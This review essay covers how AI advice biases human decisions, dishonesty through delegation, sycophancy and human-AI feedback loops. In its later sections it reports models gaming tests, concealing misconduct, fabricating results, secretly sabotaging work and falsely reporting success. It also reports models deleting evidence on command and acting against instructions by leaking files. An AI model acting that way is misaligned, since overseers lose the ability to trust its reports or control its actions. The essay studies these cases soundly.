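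If the tool's record is taken at face value, an attempt is worth 45 cents at a 10% failure rate and 25 cents at a 50% failure rate. Participants' bids were only 6 cents lower at the higher failure rate, instead of 20. The record was only a rough guide, since participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. Still, the result suggests that people notice a machine's mistakes but don't adjust to them very much.

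### A biased assistant in an easy task

Helena Matute, the psychologist who told Scientific American that AI inherits biases from humans, has also tested the reverse. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked whether people copy a machine's systematic error and whether they keep making it after the machine is gone.

Participants played clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease. They saw pictures of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and had to decide which colour was more common. For half the participants, a dark majority meant that the patient had the disease, and for the other half it meant that the patient did not. The pictures ranged from 80% to 20% dark. Before starting, everyone had to classify at least five of six practice pictures correctly.

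Some participants also saw a label, "positive" or "negative", which they believed came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the label was right for 50 of the 60 pictures. The ten wrong labels were all for pictures with 40% dark cells, so the errors were always in the same direction. These pictures were harder than the rest, but people working alone got at least 93% of them right. Vicente and Matute left them out of the opening trials of the first and third experiments so that participants would begin by trusting the advice.

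The table shows how often people misclassified the pictures on which the AI was always wrong.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (169 students), with advice | 22% | none |
| 1, without advice | 7% | none |
| 2 (199 people), with advice and then without | 35% | 18% |
| 2, without advice throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3 (197 people), with advice and then without | 37% | 33% |
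| 3, without advice and then with it | 7% | 37% |

The advice caused errors that people would not have made alone. In the second experiment, about half of the extra errors disappeared after the advice stopped, but the group was still wrong more than three times as often as people who had never had advice. In the third experiment, the error rate fell from 37% to 33%, a drop small enough that it could have been due to chance.

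In that experiment, doing the task well alone first did not protect people from the AI's influence. Their error rate rose from 7% to 37% when the AI was introduced.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may need time to start looking carefully again after relying on labels, or they may have learned the AI's rule. Pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells help to distinguish these explanations, because neither answer was correct for them and the AI had never labelled one. In the third experiment, people who had already received advice classified an average of 3.7 of the 5 such pictures in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.7 among those who had not yet received any. Inattention alone would give people no reason to favour that direction, so at least some participants had probably learned the rule.

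Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to stop participants from following its wrong advice. In the third experiment, where the advice was wrong for 10 of 40 pictures, 81% of participants reported having spotted errors. Participants also differed widely in how many errors they made. In the first experiment the mean was 2.2 errors and the standard deviation was 3.2, which suggests that many participants made few mistakes and a minority followed the labels most of the time.

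Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence behaviour "in the long term", which goes beyond their evidence. The unaided phase came straight after the aided one, so the experiments show only that the error lasted for minutes. The participants also had no experience of the disease, which was fictional.

### Whether the result holds up

The same two researchers repeated the test in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Its third experiment, with 243 people, included a group that never received advice. People who received the AI's advice without any warning misclassified 35% of the critical pictures while the AI was on and 24% after it went off. The group without advice misclassified 4% and 6% in the same two phases. The error again persisted after the advice stopped, in an analysis the researchers had registered in advance.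 This is a good replication, but it came from the same researchers and used almost the same task.

There is less evidence from working clinicians. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions. Kwong's team believed the clinicians had unintentionally worked out the model's criteria, but a case study can't rule out other reasons for the change.

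There is more evidence that professionals follow bad advice while they can see it. Vicente and Matute's 2023 paper cites a study of antidepressant prescribing in which wrong recommendations made clinicians less accurate than they were with none. It also cites an experiment by Adam and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and laypeople, although people who decided without advice were unbiased.

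If machine errors persist in people for longer than a few minutes, the bank would find it harder to check how the officer decides alone. It might switch off the score for a week and mistake what she had picked up from the model for her own judgement.

### Biased advice about job applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied advice that favoured one race, whereas the machine's bias in the tissue experiments had nothing to do with prejudice. They had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 occupations, half of them well paid, such as construction manager, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

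In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two of the qualified candidates were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Names and memberships of student and cultural organisations signalled race. Wilson and colleagues chose qualified candidates of similar quality, using ratings of their work histories from an earlier set of participants.

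Everyone did the first round without AI. In the other three, they saw balanced, moderately biased and extremely biased recommendations, in random order. To set the moderate level, Wilson and colleagues had three language models rank résumés by how closely they matched a job description, and measured how often White candidates ranked highest. Some participants saw this bias, and others saw it reversed.

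Since three is an odd number, a participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group by two to one. These are the results for the well-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 49% |
| Balanced | equal | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
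| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only candidates from the other group | 0% | 9% |

People without AI showed no preference, while those advised by a moderately biased AI reproduced its preference almost exactly. People resisted the AI's bias only when it was extreme, and then only slightly. The pattern was similar for poorly paid jobs, though some of the results involving moderate bias could have been due to chance.

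Participants could follow biased advice without being prejudiced themselves. Neither their scores on an implicit association test nor their stated beliefs about race and status helped predict how they chose. They followed advice whether it matched common stereotypes or went against them. Even those who called the recommendations poor were influenced. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, their probability of favouring White ones fell by about 45 percentage points.

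However, the design made the advice unusually easy to follow, because participants had to leave out one of four equally good candidates. Using the AI as a tie-breaker was reasonable in a single round. In the extreme rounds, anyone who accepted both recommended candidates automatically favoured their group, because the third choice had to come from outside that group. The experiment therefore shows how a firm might end up discriminating through a long series of choices that each look defensible, but not that biased advice would make recruiters reject someone they could see was better.

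### When people accept only the advice they like

A person can also combine automation bias with prejudice by accepting advice that fits their existing views and questioning the rest. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen on predictions of reoffending. Participants agreed with the algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a White defendant as low risk.

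People can turn even-handed advice into unfair results by accepting it more often for one group than for another. Suppose a program marks 40 of 100 defendants as high risk in each of two similar groups. A judge who accepts 90% of those marks in one group and 60% in the other will treat 36 people as dangerous in the first group and 24 in the second. An audit of the program alone would not detect this disparity.

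The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested both routes with people who make such decisions for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for work. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

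The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Finally, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each characteristic, including gender, counted for or against an applicant.

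The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, because the professionals overrode its suggestions to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer people of their own nationality. Before choosing, the participants had rated gender as the least important characteristic, so they may have been more willing to give up a preference about gender than one about nationality. Their choices reflected their own preferences as strongly with an AI as without one.

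The EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission's policy research team, first reported that overseers in the experiment "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was designed to be fair. Both descriptions can be true, because overseers could have followed both kinds of AI equally rarely.

The professionals, who ignored most advice, behaved very differently from the résumé screeners. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this gap. The professionals saw applicants who differed in income, education and interview score, so they had their own reasons for choosing, while the screeners had almost no such reasons.

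Professionals may also have followed discriminatory advice for financial reasons, so what looks like inattention may partly be a choice. The generic models were more accurate than the fair ones in the researchers' checks (about 92% compared with 85% in the banking task), and a professional who guessed this had a financial reason to follow them even when their advice was discriminatory. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice.

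### When the wording of the advice misleads

In all these experiments, the machine's recommendation was wrong or unfair, or the person had a bias of their own. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* that a model can also make people's decisions worse by presenting accurate facts in an unsuitable way. For example, a doctor might choose differently if the model stressed a treatment's harms over its benefits, an instance of the framing effect.

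Researchers recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and collected 939 answers to sample questions from the American medical licensing examination. Each participant answered a question alone, read an analysis by one of eight language models and could then change the answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81% of cases across the models.

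| Model | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 15.1% | 6.6% |

The advice did much more good than harm. Participants corrected roughly 27% of their wrong answers and changed about 6% of their right answers to wrong ones. More accurate doctors would have had less to gain.

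In 19 cases, a participant switched to a wrong answer after seeing an AI analysis that gave the correct one. For a question about a patient with earwax who could hear well, the analysis included the remark that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss", and a participant who had answered correctly changed their mind because of that possibility. Cheng and colleagues see this as loss aversion, since the remark drew attention to what the doctor might miss. The most common pattern in the explanations they coded was deference to the AI as an authority, which appeared in 59% of them.

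The human experiment doesn't establish that wording caused these changes. The analyses also contained arguments and facts, and the participant could have weighed the earwax remark on its merits as a medical claim. Participants explained their changes after learning the correct answer, when it is easy to find something to blame. To isolate wording, Cheng and colleagues had language models act as decision-makers and gave them the same information phrased in different ways. The models' choices still varied with the phrasing. This is useful evidence about how language models respond, but a test on people would need to vary only the wording.

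### Deciding before seeing the advice

A popular remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's answer, which should stop them from anchoring on it and force them to think the case through. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in one case its rating contradicted the witnesses.

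Half the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The rest gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. Both groups could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt.

| Correct answers | Saw the advice first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, case with wrong advice | 37% | 66% |
| Confirming or changing the wrong advice | 34% | 43% |
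| Own judgement in both cases with right advice | 63% | 35% |

The first row overstates how well the remedy works, because the people who scored 66% had not yet seen the wrong advice. When they saw it, their accuracy fell to 43%, and their remaining lead over the other group could easily be due to chance. The last row overstates the remedy's downside in the same way, because the people who scored 35% had not yet seen the correct advice.

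Wrong advice rarely convinced participants of the opposite of what the witnesses had told them, but it often made them unsure. Only 17% of all the participants accepted it outright, 39% gave the right answer when they confirmed or changed it, and the other 45% settled on a medium probability of guilt.

In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues gave 260 people nine cases with clearer evidence and asked them to rate the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's rating gave an average of 28, compared with 18 among people who had not yet seen it. Both groups still leaned towards innocence, so the strong evidence limited the harm done by the AI's rating.

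Other researchers have had better results from asking people to judge first. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier food, in which people who judged first complied less with wrong advice and performed better. They also cite an experiment by Green and Chen, in which people predicting defendants' behaviour were most accurate when they gave a judgement both before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction. Asking for a judgement first probably helps somewhat, but it doesn't stop people from abandoning that judgement later.

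The bank could also save the officer's initial judgement. If it conflicts with the model's score, the software could send the application to a colleague who has seen neither. This would preserve the kind of correct judgement that many of Agudo's participants gave up, though it would take staff time and nobody in these experiments tried it.

### Warnings, explanations and fairer advice

Warning people about AI errors is an easier safeguard. In the first of their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute told some of their 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The first two messages contain the same information, but students who read about errors misclassified 13% of the critical pictures while the AI was on, compared with 20% for those who read about correct answers and 29% for those given no figure. Only the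 difference between the students who read about errors and those given no figure was statistically reliable, and only in the later part of the AI phase.

In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors during the AI phase from about 30% to 17%. In the third experiment, the same warning barely changed the error rate, which was 32% with the warning and 35% without it.

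The warning may have protected people after the AI was turned off, but the third experiment supports this only weakly. Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that it did. With the AI off, the warned group misclassified 15% of the pictures, the unwarned group 24%, and people who had never had advice 6%. The unwarned group did significantly worse than the people without advice, and the warned group did not. But testing whether the warning worked requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and they did not differ significantly. Warned people also remained as likely as unwarned ones to extend the AI's error to the evenly split pictures.

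Warnings failed elsewhere too. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the fair one. The warnings about COMPAS that Solove and Matsumi discuss had no significant effect either. A warning about bias can even do harm by making people less willing to trust a fair model, as it did in research by Gaba and colleagues that Vicente and Matute mention.

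Explanations have a similarly weak record. The review of human-AI experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding them made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The Joint Research Centre's interface marked women down on the screen in front of the person deciding, which is about as explicit as an explanation can be, but this did not prevent discrimination either.

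As a form of training, Wilson and colleagues had some participants take the implicit association test before screening résumés instead of afterwards. These participants chose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, but none of the separate comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant. The pattern concerned which race people preferred for which jobs, and the study found no significant evidence that the test made them follow the AI less.

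Changing the advice itself worked best in these experiments. Résumé screeners who received balanced recommendations made balanced choices, and the professionals' gender bias fell when their AI ignored gender. Neither result depended on making people more vigilant. But people can override a fair model, as the persistent nationality bias showed, so a bank that fixes its model still has to monitor how its staff use the scores.

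The EU's AI Act relies heavily on human vigilance. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

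Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate oversight. The bank could test its own oversight by mixing old applications with known outcomes into the officer's queue, giving some of them deliberately wrong scores, and counting how many wrong scores she caught and how many right ones she overruled. An officer who accepted every score would fail this test, even if the model were good enough to make her look accurate on ordinary applications.

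## Dishonesty and blame when people act through machines

The loan officer at the invented bank rounds incomes up when a quarterly target is close. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 a year and the officer wants the file to show 44,000. If the bank averages her figure with one from an accurate program, she can type 48,000 to get the result she wants. Averaging independent judgements therefore offers little protection against a vice, because an officer who wants a particular result can adapt her figure to the bank's checks, which an officer who misreads a payslip doesn't do.

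Judging a vice also depends on what the person intended, which an error rate doesn't measure. If two bank officers record the same false income, one through a typing mistake and the other as a lie, the bank would retrain the first and discipline the second. When software fills in the form on an officer's instructions, the bank has to find out what she wanted, what she asked for and what she could have known.

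### Asking for a lie without saying so

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people who could profit by having an agent lie for them. In the first, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents instead of 35. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had to instruct a simple program to report them.

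| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest records to train the program on | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

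A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those offered a program used it, regardless of the method it required, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because most people dislike seeing themselves, or being seen, as liars. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to state the lie explicitly, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can collect the money without specifying how the machine should get it. The bank's officer is in a similar position when she tells the software to increase approvals by Friday. She hasn't asked it to use a false income, and she may avoid finding out whether it did.

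The results fit this explanation, though not perfectly. Rules provide no such cover, yet honesty fell by 20 points when people used them, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Handing over the act may make a lie easier even for someone who has to spell it out. Some of the 85% who did not choose the honest setting on the dial may have had no clear wish to cheat. Only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. Changing the labels did not change the result, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. Answers to questions about guilt and responsibility at the end of the experiments showed no clear pattern, so the evidence for the mechanism comes from people's behavior.

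### How people and language models respond to dishonest requests

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. On the die-roll task, participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. There was no clear evidence that they asked the language model to cheat more often than the human agent.

Köbis and colleagues gave the same requests to human agents and to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and the humans and models responded very differently. Many of the human agents refused to lie, even though they earned more if they followed their instructions. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross.

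| Requests for full cheating | Human agents who complied | Language models that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | about 40% | about 95% |
| Tax | about 25% | about 60% |

The models complied with such requests much more often than people did, so they were not simply copying how people respond. When told to declare nothing in the tax task, 35% of the human agents and 35% of the models declared all the income. The difference was that another 39% of the human agents declared part of it, a compromise the models almost never made.

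Dishonesty can therefore increase even if people request it no more often. If ten managers asked for outright lying on something like the die-roll task, human assistants would carry out about four of the requests, and these models would carry out nine or ten. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may comply at different rates.

Köbis and colleagues tried to reduce compliance by adding one of three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting. They put the message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best in both tasks. With the die rolls, it was the only message that kept cheating from being the three newer models' most common response. It is also the hardest safeguard to use widely, because the bank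 would have to foresee each kind of cheating and have its software ban it in every instruction.

The bank could also change what it asks of the officer. Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance. They also suggest always letting people do the task themselves, which 74% of participants in the later experiments said they would prefer in future. Making the officer list on a form what the software may change would probably prevent some dishonesty, but it would not prevent all of it, since a quarter of the people who had to write explicit rules wrote dishonest ones.

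### What flattery does to people's conduct

Approving responses from a model can also encourage bad conduct. Training on human approval can make models more sycophantic, and sycophancy affects how users treat other people as well as what they believe.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models explicitly endorsed what users had done or were thinking of doing 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In an example quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were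 supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on users. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a model for eight turns. Its replies either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those with the critical model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one.

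These experiments had no neutral group, because people often read replies meant to be neutral as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical model making people more willing to apologise. Nobody established who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some people who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined quarrels don't have this problem, because they came from cases where readers had blamed the person asking.

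Users trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers higher and were 13% more willing to return to it. In one experiment, participants who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling advice as machine-made is therefore unlikely to reduce its influence. If the bank's officer asks a chatbot whether rounding up an income was reasonable, it may give her an excuse, and she may be more willing to consult it again as a result.

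### Cheating that training can reward

When people turn a dial towards profit, the dishonest intent comes from them, as does the desire for approval when they consult a flattering model. But a model can also misbehave when nobody wants it to. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. METR defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same setup. In one task the model put code in its trial submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another the model extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

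The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. Its staff also caution that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges instances of cheating in its own documentation for the model.

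METR doesn't explain how the model came to cheat. Programmers describe similar tricks online, so human writing may have contributed. But training on automatically scored tasks can reward cheating even when the model has no example to copy, much as the program that crashed a simulated plane received a perfect score.

Suppose honest attempts at a programming task pass the automatic check 40% of the time, and attempts that trick the check pass 90% of the time. At first, 1% of the model's attempts use a trick. If each round of training weights each kind of attempt by how often it passes, the share that use a trick rises to 37% after five rounds and 97% after ten.

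Engineers can score any cheating they detect as a failure. If they catch 60% of the tricks, the pass rate for tricks drops from 90% to 36%, and training favours honest work. But if the task is so hard that honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, training still favours tricks even when engineers catch 90% of them, because tricks then pass 9% of the time. Training rewards only the tricks that engineers miss, so it may also favour concealment.

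The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour. But it says a future model that seemed to misbehave much less could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection.

Models can also mislead the people they work for in simpler ways during ordinary office work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The models typically guessed results, swapped in other sources of information or fabricated files. Instructions meant to prevent this reduced it only slightly. At the bank, software that can't open a payslip might make up an income, and the file would look the same as if the officer had lied.

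### Who gets the blame

If the false income comes to light, the officer's name is on the application. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

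One of Elish's examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and when Elish wrote, the driver was the one who might face criminal charges. Another example is Three Mile Island, where early news reports blamed the accident mainly on human error, even though the plant's instruments were misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring blockage, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate her idea, so they show that blame can fall this way but not how often it does.

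Responsibility can also be shared so widely that nobody accepts it. At the bank, a manager set the target, the officer asked for more approvals, the supplier rewarded the model for completing tasks, and the software entered the false figure. The manager, the officer and the supplier can each say, perhaps truthfully, that they never asked for a lie.

Always holding the person in charge responsible would be fair to the participants who turned the dial to maximum profit, because they could have chosen accuracy, but unfair to an operator with faulty instruments. Blame should depend on what the person could see and change. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence of this than delegating to a person. If the bank keeps the officer's instructions, the software's changes and a record of what her screen showed, it can distinguish an officer who invited the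 false figure from one who had only two minutes to check forty forms.

### When machines refuse or report

A machine could also stop a dishonest person, by refusing to help or by alerting someone. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models on a fictional case. Each model monitored a company's staff messages, with instructions to protect the company's profits and delete messages that could create legal liability. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to confront the chief executive and ended up bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the model to delete everything the employee had sent.

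Twelve models complied in at least five of their ten runs, and seven of those complied every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 never complied, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. Small changes to the story affected whether models complied. In earlier trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes complied when the signs of injury were subtler, and GPT-4.1, which always complied in the main test, refused if the chief executive openly mentioned murder. These results come from a single scenario, and the four models that behaved well may have recognised it as a test.

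The same model can also act differently from one run to the next. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, the model sent investors a misleading notice and removed the payment from a spreadsheet, but refused to rewrite the board's minutes. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, passed details from the founder's files to a lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so these runs show what the model can do but don't measure how often it does it.

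Anthropic disclosed that Claude 4 might contact the authorities if a user told it to take initiative and showed it evidence of misconduct. Other developers' models may do the same. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, drew on a test that Theo Browne built for other models and concluded that the behaviour was less unusual than people had assumed.

A model that objects to its instructions may resist them secretly. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on an AI experiment that it had opposed. It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, in one case replacing the experiment's key data with zeros and reporting success. Ten of the other 11 models never secretly sabotaged the work, though many interfered openly.

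Even a well-meant report can do harm if the model is wrong. Suppose the bank's software reviews 10,000 applications, of which 10 are fraudulent. If it detects 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it accuses about 100 innocent people along with the 9 guilty ones. Sending all those names to the police would be reckless. It would be safer for the software to refuse to continue and pass the file to someone at the bank who has the authority to investigate and is not the person who gave the instruction.

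## What happens when people and models learn from each other repeatedly

Each year the invented bank retrains its lending model on decisions the officer made while seeing its scores, so she and the model learn from each other. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) call this a feedback loop, in which people's choices become training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices train its next version. A bias that does little harm at first could grow or fade with each round.

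### What decides whether a bias grows

In the simplest case, two numbers settle the matter. Suppose the model returns γ (gamma) times the bias in the decisions it learned from, and the officer then moves a fraction α (alpha) of the way from her own bias towards the model's. Each round multiplies her bias by:

1 + α(γ − 1)

The officer began by scoring self-employed applicants 3 points too low. If γ is 1.2, the model scores them 3.6 points too low. If α is 0.3, she then moves 30% of the way from her score to the model's and scores them 3.18 points too low, so her bias has grown by 6%. After ten rounds, her scores are 5.4 points too low, a bias 79% larger than at the start. If γ is 0.8 instead, her bias shrinks by 6% a round and falls to 1.6 points after ten rounds.

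The value of α affects only how fast the bias changes, so a bank that persuades its staff to rely less on the model will slow the growth of a bias without reversing it. Correction from outside can reverse it. In this example, repayment records would do just enough to stop the growth if they led the officer to drop 6% of her bias each round.

The model may also add a bias of its own. Suppose it returns 80% of the officer's bias and takes off another point because of faulty income data. Her bias then moves toward 5 points wherever it started, even if she had no prejudice, because at 5 points the model returns 4 from her and adds 1 of its own.

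### One pass round the loop

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured both what models learn from people and what people learn from models, in experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, so an unbiased person would answer "more sad" 50% of the time.

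The first 50 people answered "more sad" for 53.1% of the sets. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on their 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65.3% of new sets. The lean toward "more sad" grew from about 3 points above 50% to about 15, which makes γ about 5.

The researchers suspected that the noise in people's answers was the cause. People were right only 63% of the time, so their answers often gave the network little to learn from, and leaning towards the more common answer helped it match more of the labels. To check, they trained the network on two artificial sets of labels with the same 3-point lean. The network's lean stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it answered "more sad" every time when they were otherwise random.

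When a model that copies people has to choose between two answers, it can turn their noise into extra bias instead of just removing it.

A new group of 50 people first did the task alone and then with the network. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed 33% of the answers that differed from the network's. More tellingly, they learned to lean toward "more sad", as the network did, even before seeing its answer to a set. Working alone, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, their initial answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last of six blocks.

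Glickman and Sharot describe this as an increase in people's initial bias, but in this group practice had already removed that bias before the network appeared. The first 50 people had also leaned much more in their opening block (56.7%) than later on (51.9%). Because the network learned from all of their answers, it picked up an early bias that people were losing with practice, and then passed it on to others.

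### The source of the advice and its label

People had little such effect on each other. Another 50 people studied 100 of the first group's answers and then judged new sets alone. They said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. When a further 50 people saw those answers, their share of "more sad" judgements barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

The people in the middle of that chain were biased by only 5 points, so they had less bias to pass on. Glickman and Sharot therefore tested two more groups, misleading each about the source of the answers. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and the other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

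| Whose answers participants saw | Whose they thought they were | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block | Disputed answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | An AI's | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| The network's | A person's | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| People's | An AI's | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| People's | A person's | 51.5% on average | no clear rise | 11% |

Both the source and the label affected how people's bias grew. The label most clearly affected how often participants changed their answers. When they disagreed with an answer they thought came from an AI, they switched about a third of the time, whether or not an AI had produced it. This can be reasonable, since participants had been told that the AI was "trained to perform the task", and an AI that does a task better than people deserves more weight.

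### Accurate machines and biased pictures

In another experiment, 120 people watched moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. They worked with three simple programs. One was always right, one gave answers about 25 points too high, and one made random errors in both directions that were as large on average as the biased program's. Participants gave their estimate and decided how much weight to put on the program before seeing its answer, so they could learn from it over time but could not copy it.

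People's average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points with the biased program, and their average miss fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the accurate one. The random errors had no significant effect on either measure. In follow-up experiments with a single program and more practice, the biased program produced a bias of 5 points and the accurate one reduced the average miss by 3.6 points.

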